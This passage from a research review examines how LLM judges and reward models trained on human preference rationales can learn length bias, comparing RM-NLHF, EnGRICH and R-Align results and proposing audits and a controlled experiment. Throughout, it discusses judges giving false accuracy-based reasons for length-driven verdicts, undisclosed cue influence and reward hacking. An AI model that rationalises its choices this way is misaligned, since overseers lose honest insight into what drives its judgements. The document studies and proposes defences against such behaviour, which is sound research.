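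A specific point can still be false, and the model that writes the checklist is not allowed to correct it, because its instructions tell it to restate what the raters wrote without independent evaluation. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The first response says that Geoffrey Howe may have called himself mesmerised by her, and explains that this would have been a metaphor, not a claim of hypnosis. The checklist faults this response for leaving the user's false premise unaddressed, which is doubtful given that explanation. One rater remarked that the man's first name was really Douglas, but the model discarded this as extraneous, even though Douglas Hurd served in Thatcher's cabinet and is probably the person the user meant.

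The instructions also let the model use details from the conversation to make a vague comment specific. The model could then expand "more accurate" into evidence the rater never gave, although another instruction forbids adding points the rater didn't mention. The researchers inspected 93 checklists and found them faithful to the raters' rationales, but this check can't show whether the rationales reflected what drove the labels.

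The filter should help most with raters who choose by length and write a generic rationale. It would help less with a rater who writes that the short answer "gives the wrong year for parliament's move", because that claim is specific, false and easy for a judge to repeat. It would also keep a true and specific reason that played no part in the choice, but such a misdescription does little harm.

### Gains on tests with an independent answer key

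Wang and colleagues compared the product rule with outcome-only training on HelpSteer3, using the same procedure and changing only the reward.

| Judge | RM-Bench, outcome-only | RM-Bench, product rule | JudgeBench, outcome-only | JudgeBench, product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.6 | 86.7 | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9 | 87.1 | 75.7 | 82.0 |

The average score on the two benchmarks rose from 76.8 to 82.9 for the smaller judge and from 80.3 to 84.6 for the larger one. Most of the improvement came from JudgeBench, which tests judges on difficult questions of knowledge, reasoning, math and code.

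The RM-Bench gain is smaller but more relevant to length. A judge that only learned to justify a preference for stylish answers should not improve on RM-Bench, so the gain is evidence that matching human rationales can correct a judge. The evidence would be stronger with separate results for the Hard split, where the more stylish response is wrong, because a judge that got better at spotting errors could raise its overall score while relying on style as much as before. The main results are broken down by subject instead. The larger judge improved most on chat, from 68.7 to 74.9, and hardly changed on math and safety.

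In RM-NLHF, Wang and colleagues had a language model write several solutions to each problem in HumanEval+, a coding benchmark that checks programs by running tests. A judge then picked one solution per problem as the best.

| Solutions to choose from | Outcome-only judge | RM-NLHF judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| 4 | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| 8 | 75.0% | 86.0% |

The language model's own success rate was 77.1%. The outcome-only judge did slightly worse and did not improve when it had more solutions to choose from, while the RM-NLHF judge improved steadily. Program tests don't depend on what raters like, so better rationalisation alone could not have produced this gain. The difference between the judges was much smaller on a set of math problems, at 67.6% against 66.0% with eight solutions.

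The rationale bonus modestly improved the judge's own average accuracy. The published overall score for the 7-billion-parameter RM-NLHF judge is 64.8, but its seven benchmark scores average 63.4. Without the bonus, the average was 61.6, so the bonus added about 1.9 points, not the 3.2 implied by the published figures.

Assistants trained with these judges improved too. In the product-rule experiment, the assistant scored 69.1 on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, compared with 62.0 for an assistant trained with the outcome-only judge. On hard prompts the scores were 21.2 and 19.1, with overlapping confidence intervals. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative prompts contain implicit requirements, such as strict word limits, that a judge checks more carefully when its reward depends on specific points.

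The assistant trained with RM-NLHF beat its outcome-only counterpart in 52% of comparisons and lost in 39%, averaged over four language models acting as judges. It also wrote shorter answers. This drop in length is the most direct sign in these papers that matching rationales can reduce a preference for length, but it may depend on what the rationales discussed. HelpSteer3 raters sometimes criticise a response for being too verbose, and a judge rewarded for repeating that criticism would favour shorter answers. Raters who prefer longer answers but give accuracy as their reason would not make that criticism.

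Wang and colleagues also found that the RM-NLHF judge used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often than the outcome-only judge, and "comprehensive", "clear" and "detailed" less often. Together with the code results, this looks like a real improvement. The wording alone would not establish one, because a judge would show the same shift if it were trained on data from raters who chose answers for their length but cited correctness in their rationales.

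### How much of the gain comes from human reasons?

Li and colleagues re-ran both earlier methods on two smaller judges and found almost no benefit over outcome-only training. In the table, "rationale consistency" is their version of the product-rule method.

| Training reward | Qwen3-4B, seven benchmarks | Qwen3-4B, RM-Bench | Gemma3-12B, seven benchmarks | Gemma3-12B, RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
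| Outcome only | 65.9 | 73.8 | 67.4 | 72.6 |
| Rationale consistency | 65.9 | 73.6 | 66.6 | 71.2 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 74.0 | 67.2 | 71.9 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 75.1 | 70.3 | 74.7 |

The comparison is unfair to rationale consistency, which had only 12,000 pairs because it needs a human critique for each one, while outcome-only training had 60,000. Nearly matching outcome-only training with a fifth of the data is arguably a good result. RM-NLHF used all 60,000 pairs, so its near-tie is harder to attribute to a lack of data. Differences in judge size, training data and settings could all affect the results, and researchers who present a new method may tune the older ones less carefully. Still, these results make the earlier gains less certain, including the gain on RM-Bench.

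EnGRICH improved on outcome-only training by about 3 points for both judges. In one ablation, the researchers retrained Gemma3-12B but stopped training the checklist writer after it had learned from human critiques. The judge's average over the seven benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 66.7, slightly below outcome-only training. The human critiques were therefore not enough on their own, and the checklist writer also had to adapt during the judge's training, when most of its data came from pairs with only labels.

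On those pairs, the checklist writer earns more when its checklist gives higher scores to judgements that match the label than to judgements that don't. If *q*⁺ and *q*⁻ are the scores of one judgement of each kind, the reward for that comparison is

$$\ln \sigma(q^{+} - q^{-})$$

A checklist that scores the label-matching judgement 0.8 and the other 0.3 receives a reward of −0.47, while one that reverses the scores receives −0.97. If the labels are accurate, this difference should teach the checklist writer which points distinguish good responses.

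If length drove the labels, the same reward could teach the judge to list criteria that long answers meet. For the Canberra question, "explains the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne" would favour the answer labelled as better, while "gives the correct date" would favour the other one. The judge would earn a bonus for mentioning the rivalry. This is an inference, since Li and colleagues did not test biased labels, though they acknowledge that the learned criteria may reflect biases in the human feedback.

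EnGRICH also produced a somewhat better assistant. The assistant's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 was 42.8, compared with 40.5 after training with an outcome-only judge.

### Reference rationales written to fit the label

R-Align is more exposed to bad labels because a language model writes most of its reference rationales. For training data that has only labels, Lai and colleagues give Gemini-3-Pro the prompt, both responses and the label. They instruct it to explain why the labelled response is better, not to decide which response wins. They tell it to look first for factual errors in the losing response, then for other important differences. If it finds neither, it must explain how minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting justify the label.

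The instructions don't let Gemini reject the label. For the Canberra pair, it would have to conclude that the long answer is better even if it detected the wrong date. Its rationale might correctly cite the long answer's additional historical background, or it might include a made-up fault in the short one. A judge would then earn full reward only by choosing the long answer and giving the same justification.

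The reference could sometimes describe what drove the label better than the rater did. A rater might choose the longer of two equally accurate responses but write "more accurate". Gemini never sees that rationale, so it may find no difference in substance and credit the formatting or the extra detail. The judge would keep the rater's bias, but its rationale would show it. But the instructions put accuracy ahead of style, so Gemini will probably cite accuracy wherever it can make a plausible case for it, much as people give plausible reasons in Nisbett and Wilson's account.

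Gemini often has to write a rationale for a label it would not have chosen. Its own verdicts match 92.0% of the labels on RewardBench 2, 78.1% on HelpSteer3 and 62.7% on PPE-Preference, a set of human preferences. On PPE-Preference, it would therefore have disagreed with about 37% of the labels that its reference rationales support. Some of these disagreements are matters of taste, and others are presumably Gemini's mistakes. But if length drove some of the labels, pairs in which the longer response is worse should be common among these disagreements.

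For the HelpSteer3 pairs, which come with human critiques, Gemini merges three raters' comments into one rationale. Lai and colleagues tell it to treat the raters' findings as true and not to overrule them from its own knowledge. They also tell it to side with whoever points out an objective error, but to make the final verdict agree with the majority. Those last two instructions would conflict if two raters called the long answer about Canberra more accurate and the third noticed the wrong date.

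R-Align lowered the judges' spurious correctness much more than it raised their label accuracy.

| Judge and test set | Label accuracy, outcome-only | Label accuracy, R-Align | Spurious correctness, outcome-only | Spurious correctness, R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 46.9 | 29.2 |
| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 88.1 | 92.0 | 29.0 | 14.6 |
| 14B, PPE-Preference | 65.7 | 65.7 | 45.7 | 26.9 |
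| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 44.6 | 34.6 |
| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 89.2 | 89.8 | 25.9 | 21.7 |
| 8B, PPE-Preference | 63.7 | 63.6 | 47.4 | 34.9 |

Accuracy rose by more than a point only for the larger judge on RewardBench 2. On PPE-Preference, that judge's accuracy stayed at 65.7% while spurious correctness fell by 19 points. The judge could have reached similar verdicts for better reasons, or it could equally have learned to give more acceptable reasons for verdicts it would have reached anyway. The metric can't distinguish between these explanations because Gemini wrote both the training and test references.

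The scores of assistants trained with these judges are some evidence that the judges really improved. Over eight benchmarks, an assistant trained with the 14B R-Align judge averaged 61.7, compared with 59.4 for outcome-only training. For the 8B judges, the averages were 59.7 and 57.6. The clearest gains were on tests of general conversation. Some other scores fell, including instruction following on IFBench, which dropped from 30.3 to 26.9 with the 8B judge. All the assistants were trained under a limit on length, so these results can't show whether R-Align reduced a preference for long answers.

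Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the reference rationales and could penalise a valid reason that the reference doesn't mention. They think this matters little in practice because the strongest language models usually agree with the references. This agreement shows that the same reasons seem persuasive across models, but it would also occur if a rater chose by length and both the reference and the models cited accuracy as a more respectable explanation.

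Wang and colleagues are more cautious about machine-written references. They say it remains unclear whether such rationales preserve the way humans judge, and note that even the strongest models recover less than 40% of the points human raters make. Their own method avoids the problem by using human rationales for every pair, but the cost limits how far they can scale it.

### How a judge can match reasons without using them

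When Wang and colleagues rewarded the judge only for its rationale, it began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. The reward did not depend on the verdict, so training did not push the judge toward conclusions that followed from its reasons.

This failure suggests that training can separate a judge's reasons from its verdict. Multiplying the two scores realigns the verdict with the label, but it doesn't require the judge to base the verdict on its reasons. A judge could earn full reward by learning to predict what raters prefer and, separately, what they say. If raters choose by length and cite accuracy, that judge would do the same. This is an inference from the reward formula. Reasons and verdict have less room to diverge when rationales are specific and accurate, because the faults that raters list usually do support their choice.

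In the RM-NLHF experiments, the judge earned the reward in cruder ways. When Wang and colleagues measured only the share of the human's points that the judge recovered, it listed far too many criticisms, which made it more likely that some would match. They switched to a score that also penalises extra points, but after long training the judge began to repeat the same criticism, and its verdicts became less accurate even as its rationale reward rose. They then instructed the checking model to look for repetition first.

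They also gave no bonus when the verdict contradicted the label. In a test on HelpSteer3, judges that picked the wrong response had almost always written critiques that differed from the human ones, which the researchers took as evidence that the judges' critiques were flawed. Rewarding matching rationales regardless of the verdict lowered the average score from 63.4 to 62.8. The rule makes sense if the labels are right. But if a rater overlooks the wrong date in the long answer about Canberra, a judge that catches it will disagree with both the label and the rater's critique, and the rule will treat the judge as wrong about both.

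## How can misdescribing rationales be detected and handled?

A developer can check the preference data for misdescribing rationales before training and check the reward model afterwards. Both checks are necessary because a model can learn to favour length even when most of the rationales in its data are honest.

### Auditing the dataset

Conflict pairs, in which the longer response is less correct, are the best place to start. Someone who has not seen the labels or rationales decides which response in each pair is more correct, for example by running the code or looking up the date. If the rater chose the less correct response and wrote "more accurate", the rationale is false. In the invented dataset, checking 100 random pairs would find about 35 false rationales, and checking 100 conflict pairs would find about 80. The developer also needs to check some pairs in which the longer response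 is more correct, where only about 5% of rationales would be false. Careless raters would make mistakes at similar rates in both groups, so a gap this large suggests that length drove the labels.

A fact-check misses rationales that are true of the responses but played no part in the choice. The developer can estimate how common these are by comparing how often raters cite correctness with how much it affects their choices. The invented raters cite it every time, but it changes how often they choose the longer response by only 15 percentage points, from 80% when that response is less correct to 95% when it is more correct. In real data, longer responses may also be better in ways nobody measured, so the developer needs to check the result using altered pairs.

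Showing raters the same item twice reveals unstable choices. Ghafouri and colleagues found a PRISM participant who rated an identical greeting and reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, 16.7% of ratings of equivalently worded harmful requests differed by more than 30 points out of 100. A rationale for such an unstable judgement is unlikely to describe a settled reason. But consistency checks cannot detect people who consistently apply an unintended criterion, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, so a rater who always judges by length would pass.

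The padding test suggested earlier for judges would reveal more. If a rater rejects the short answer about Canberra but chooses it after someone pads it, and writes "more accurate" both times, the two rationales cannot both be true.

Tests like this are fairly cheap. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid participants $1 per submission and collected three judgements on each of 100 length pairs, for a total of about $300. That was enough to find an overall dislike of padding, but not to show reliably which response people preferred in a given pair. The researchers scored agreement as 1 when all three people agreed and two-thirds when they split two to one, and the length pairs averaged 71.9%. Random choices between the two responses would average 75%, or somewhat less with the option to declare a tie, which these participants had.

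### Auditing the trained model

A developer can test many more altered pairs with a reward model. Kim and colleagues used the length-only test described earlier and flagged 47.4% of 49,861 pairs as length-driven. However, they had replaced the dataset's labels with a reference reward model's preferences and kept only pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer. The figure therefore applies to that model on selected pairs, and human raters may follow length much less often.

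For a generative judge, the developer should record both the verdict and the reason. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-way test that would also work well for length. It points a misleading cue at one answer, then at another, and checks whether the model follows the cue both times. To test a judge for length, the developer would pad response A in one test and response B in the other. If the judge picks the padded response each time, length drove the verdict. Padding only one response would miss some of these cases, because the judge might have chosen that response anyway.

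Turpin and colleagues combine the two measurements into a rate of undisclosed influence:

$$\text{undisclosed} = \text{share that follow the cue} \times (1 - \text{share of those that admit it})$$

If a judge follows the padding in 40% of pairs and cites length in its rationale in a tenth of those cases, length influences 36% of its verdicts without being disclosed. The developer can also count how often the judge calls the padded response more accurate in both tests. Even without checking the facts, the developer can tell that at least one of those claims is false.

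Counting how often rationales mention length is less informative than measuring how much that count changes when responses are padded. Ferreira and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their experiment with forbidden solutions to math problems. Before any further training, access to the solutions raised the model's accuracy by 18.1 points but its mentions of them by only 1.6 points.

### Collecting evidence before the verdict

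Tapwal and colleagues tested two prompts meant to keep judges from being swayed by padding and a confident tone. One lists criteria such as accuracy and completeness. With the other, called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge writes notes on each criterion, supports them with quotations, and then scores both summaries from 0 to 5 using only those notes. The total determines the verdict.

| Range across five judges | Standard prompt | Criteria named | Evidence first |
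|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that moved towards padding | 4–11% | 9–14% | 0–2% |
| Explanations whose language matched the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |
| Explanations whose language matched the assertive tone | 48–67% | 50–70% | 18–26% |
| Equivalent summaries called a tie | about 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |

Collecting evidence first nearly eliminated the effect of padding on verdicts. More ties leave fewer verdicts for padding to change, but ties don't fully explain the result, because naming the criteria also produced many ties and made the judges more susceptible to padding. The order of the output may explain part of the difference. Tapwal and colleagues describe the criteria prompt as making the judge reason before it decides, but the published prompt puts the verdict before the explanation.

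Most of the summaries were paraphrases of each other, so the experiment cannot show whether collecting evidence helps a judge find the better response. It also tested prompts on existing models, not on judges trained with misdescribing rationales. Such a judge might write biased notes and then score them consistently. For the Canberra pair, quoting the year 1901 would make the error easier to check, but the judge would still have to know that the correct year is 1927.

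The extra steps take time, although Tapwal and colleagues did not measure how much. They also produce more ties, which is a problem if the developer needs a winner for every pair. Human raters could follow the same procedure, quoting the passages that matter before they choose, but this would slow them down and probably change some of their choices.

### Training on altered pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the training data instead. They took pairs in which neither response had a particular feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing response, and kept the original winner. Further training on these pairs teaches the reward model not to score a response higher for having the feature. When the feature was length, they used 1,000 altered pairs.

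Averaged over the five features, the models' disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often models and people chose the altered response fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The results varied by feature. This table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Model chose the altered response | Model disagreed with people |
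|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The method clearly worked for vagueness and jargon. For length, the models chose the longer version less often but did not clearly agree with people more. People chose the shorter version in about two-thirds of the length pairs, so a model that moved 15 points towards shorter responses at random should disagree with people about 5 points less. The models' disagreement fell by 3.4 points. They may have learned to prefer shorter answers without getting better at recognising padding.

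This method, like the length swaps considered earlier, keeps the original label even when it is wrong. Adding such a copy of every pair would still remove the preference for length in the invented dataset. When training a judge, the developer could attach the original rationale to each copy. "More accurate" would then describe the shorter response in every copy, which should weaken the phrase's association with length. This is an inference, since Bharadwaj and colleagues trained only scalar reward models.

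### Dropping or relabelling pairs

If a rationale fails a fact-check, the developer could drop the pair. In the invented dataset, as noted earlier, a reward model that can recognise correct answers would then learn to follow correctness. Dropping pairs would do little for a model that can't recognise them, because most of the dropped pairs would be conflict pairs. The longer response would still win 570 of the remaining 650 pairs (88%, compared with 89% before). Giving each of the 80 remaining conflict pairs about seven times the weight would remove the longer response's advantage.

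Filtering also changes whose judgements count. Ghafouri and colleagues found that, among annotators who rated harmful content, the less consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, so removing inconsistent annotators raises the average harm rating. They leave open whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

Relabelling keeps the pair but changes which response is marked as better. Kim and colleagues relabelled the pairs that failed their length test, and added pairs of equally long responses in which they had made one worse. They then retrained a 3-billion-parameter reward model and used it to train an assistant.

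| | Original reward model | Retrained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when people preferred a much shorter response | 24.9% | 49.3% |
| RewardBench, overall | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| RewardBench, chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| Assistant's length-adjusted win rate | 19.0% | 37.2% |
| Assistant's plain win rate | 28.5% | 32.6% |
| Average length of the assistant's answers | 2,048 | 1,118 |

The retrained model no longer favoured longer responses, but its score of 49.3% is about chance, so it had not learned to recognise good short answers. Its score on the chat part of RewardBench fell sharply. The assistant still improved, even on the win rate that does not adjust for length.

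This approach took a lot of compute. Kim and colleagues generated about 945,000 altered comparisons from 50,000 original pairs and had to retrain the whole reward model. A version that trained only a small set of added weights took less compute but left accuracy on the shorter responses at 24.8%.

Relabelling can also impose a criterion the rater does not hold. A rater who prefers the long answer about Canberra may want the historical background and care little about the date. Changing the label to favour the short answer replaces that preference with the developer's view that accuracy should come first. That seems reasonable for a factual question when the guidelines already put correctness first. It is harder to defend when someone asks for emotional support and the rater uses "helpful" to mean comforting. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend improving the question when raters interpret a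 criterion differently. One way would be to ask which response the rater likes more and which is more accurate, and store the answers as separate labels.

### Naming the driver in the training prompt

A developer who knows that length drives many labels could say so during training. The closest evidence comes from inoculation prompting, in which researchers instruct a model to show an unwanted behaviour while training it on examples of that behaviour, then remove the instruction when they use the model. Because the instruction already explains the behaviour, the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit.

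Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this with restaurant reviews. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a sentiment score of 3 or 4, and other reviews scored 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern. Ordinary training made Llama 3 8B rely on ambiance and lowered its accuracy. When the training prompt said that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment, the model recovered most of the lost accuracy. Prompts that instead named food or shoe size did much worse.

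This resembles the difference between a rationale that correctly describes what drove the label and one that misdescribes it. If the same effect occurs in preference data, "raters here prefer longer responses" should protect a reward model better than "raters here prefer more accurate responses". However, the review labels were correct, while many labels in conflict pairs are wrong. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model entirely on programs written to pass one visible test and fail others. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training, so the method can work even when every training example is bad.

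Inoculation prompting may be safe to apply to mixed preference data, since Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance on the main tasks when the training data did not contain the unwanted behaviour. But the developer has to know in advance what drove the labels, and small changes in the prompt's wording can matter. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". The researchers also saw signs that longer training weakens the prompt's effect.

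Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found that later prompts can bring the behaviour back. After inoculating a model trained on insecure code, they could still elicit broader misbehaviour with the prompt "You write secure code". A judge inoculated against length bias might return to favouring longer answers when told to ignore length, although nobody in these studies tested a judge.

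Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation prompting only in training that imitates fixed examples. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a report that inoculation reduced the broader misbehaviour caused by reward hacking by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning. The paper also tests replacing the instruction with small sets of added weights. The simplest version strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but preserved less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did.

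### Teaching the judge to admit the driver

A developer could instead rewrite the rationale that the judge learns to produce, changing "more accurate" to "longer and more detailed". Inoculation removes the statement about length before anyone uses the model, but this judge would keep writing it. The aim is to disclose the preference for length, which the judge may keep.

Turpin and colleagues tested disclosure with Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions that contained cues to wrong answers, such as a professor's supposed opinion. They found cases where a cue had changed the model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. They had Claude Sonnet 4 edit the reasoning to admit the cue's influence, then trained Llama on the edited text. Next, they used reinforcement learning to reward Llama for following the cues, much as outcome-only training rewards a judge for matching length-driven labels.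 The table gives results for five cues that were left out of the training on edited reasoning.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Answers that followed the cue | Those that admitted it | All answers with undisclosed influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | over 99% | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | over 99% | 1% | 99% |
| Training to admit cues | over 99% | 94% | 6% |

Training the model to ignore cues worked at first, but the biased reward undid it and left the model less likely to admit what it was doing. By analogy, a developer who corrects a judge's preference for length and then trains it further on length-driven labels could end up with a judge that is just as biased but harder to catch. Training the model to admit cues lowered accuracy only slightly. It scored 63% on ordinary questions after reinforcement learning, compared with 65% for the model without the extra stage.

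Disclosure would let a developer discard verdicts that cite length or send them to a person for review. But Turpin and colleagues could test whether each cue had changed each answer, whereas a developer can seldom tell from a rater's label whether length decided it. Rewriting every rationale in a dataset to cite length would replace some honest references to accuracy with false admissions. It would be safer to rewrite only the rationales in conflict pairs where the rater chose the longer response and a fact-check has shown that "more accurate" is false. Even then, the rater might have chosen that response for its warmth or confident tone.

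Ferreira and colleagues instead gave the reward model more information. They removed the forbidden cue from the prompt, checked whether the answer changed, and gave the reward model the result along with the explanation. This reduced misleading explanations in their two settings. To apply the method to a judge, a developer would compare its verdicts before and after equalising the responses' lengths. If the verdict changed but the judge's rationale mentioned only accuracy, the developer would withhold the reward for the rationale. This would require at least one altered response and one extra judgement per training pair.

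### An experiment that would separate the outcomes

An experimenter could test directly what a reward model learns from misdescribing rationales by controlling both what drives the label and the reason given for it. Each question would have a checkable answer and four responses: short and correct, short and incorrect, long and correct, and long and incorrect. A program would choose the winner of each pair by a fixed rule, and the experimenter would vary the rationales separately.

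| Labelling rule | Accurate rationale | Misdescribing rationale | Irrelevant rationale | No rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The longer response wins | "It is longer" | "It is more correct" | "It uses British spelling" | Label only |
| The more correct response wins | "It is more correct" | "It is longer" | "It uses British spelling" | Label only |

Training a scalar reward model and a generative judge under each condition gives 16 combinations. The scalar model could be trained to predict the rationale as well as the label, and the judge could be trained to write the rationale before its verdict. The wording of the rationales should vary so that the result does not depend on a single phrase. The experimenter should also report separately on pairs where the misdescribing rationale is true of the responses, because these pairs may teach the model something useful about correctness.

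A second version could use human rationales. The experimenter would show people the program's choice without revealing the rule, and ask them why someone might prefer that response. Their explanations would be realistic, and the experimenter would still know what drove the choice, although explaining someone else's choice is different from explaining one's own.

The three main outcomes are the weight on length in pairs that differ only in padding, accuracy on new conflict pairs, and the share of the judge's claims about correctness that are false. The most important comparison is between misdescribing rationales and no rationales when length drives the labels.

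| Outcome, compared with labels alone | Correction | Noise | Rationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on length | Falls | Stays similar or weakens | Stays similar or rises |
| Accuracy on conflict pairs | Rises above 50% if the correction is strong | Stays low or drifts towards 50% | Stays low or falls |
| Accuracy when the longer response is more correct | Stays high | Falls towards 50% | Stays high |
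| False claims about correctness | Become rare | Favour either response | Favour the longer response |

Accuracy on conflict pairs is not enough to tell whether rationales have corrected a model's reliance on length. A model that follows length gets almost all of these pairs wrong, so rationales that merely made it learn less would raise its accuracy towards 50%, which could look like a correction. Weaker learning would also lower accuracy on pairs in which the longer response is more correct, so the experimenter can use those pairs to tell the difference.

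The comparison with irrelevant rationales would show whether the content of "more correct" matters or whether any extra text has the same effect. The comparison with accurate rationales would show whether a judge that learns to write "longer" only discloses its preference for length or also has a weaker one.

The test set would need to be larger than those in some of the studies above. Distinguishing 20% accuracy on conflict pairs from 25% takes about 1,100 pairs for each model, assuming independent samples, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experimenter should also repeat each condition several times because training results vary from run to run. Five runs of all 16 combinations would require training 80 models.
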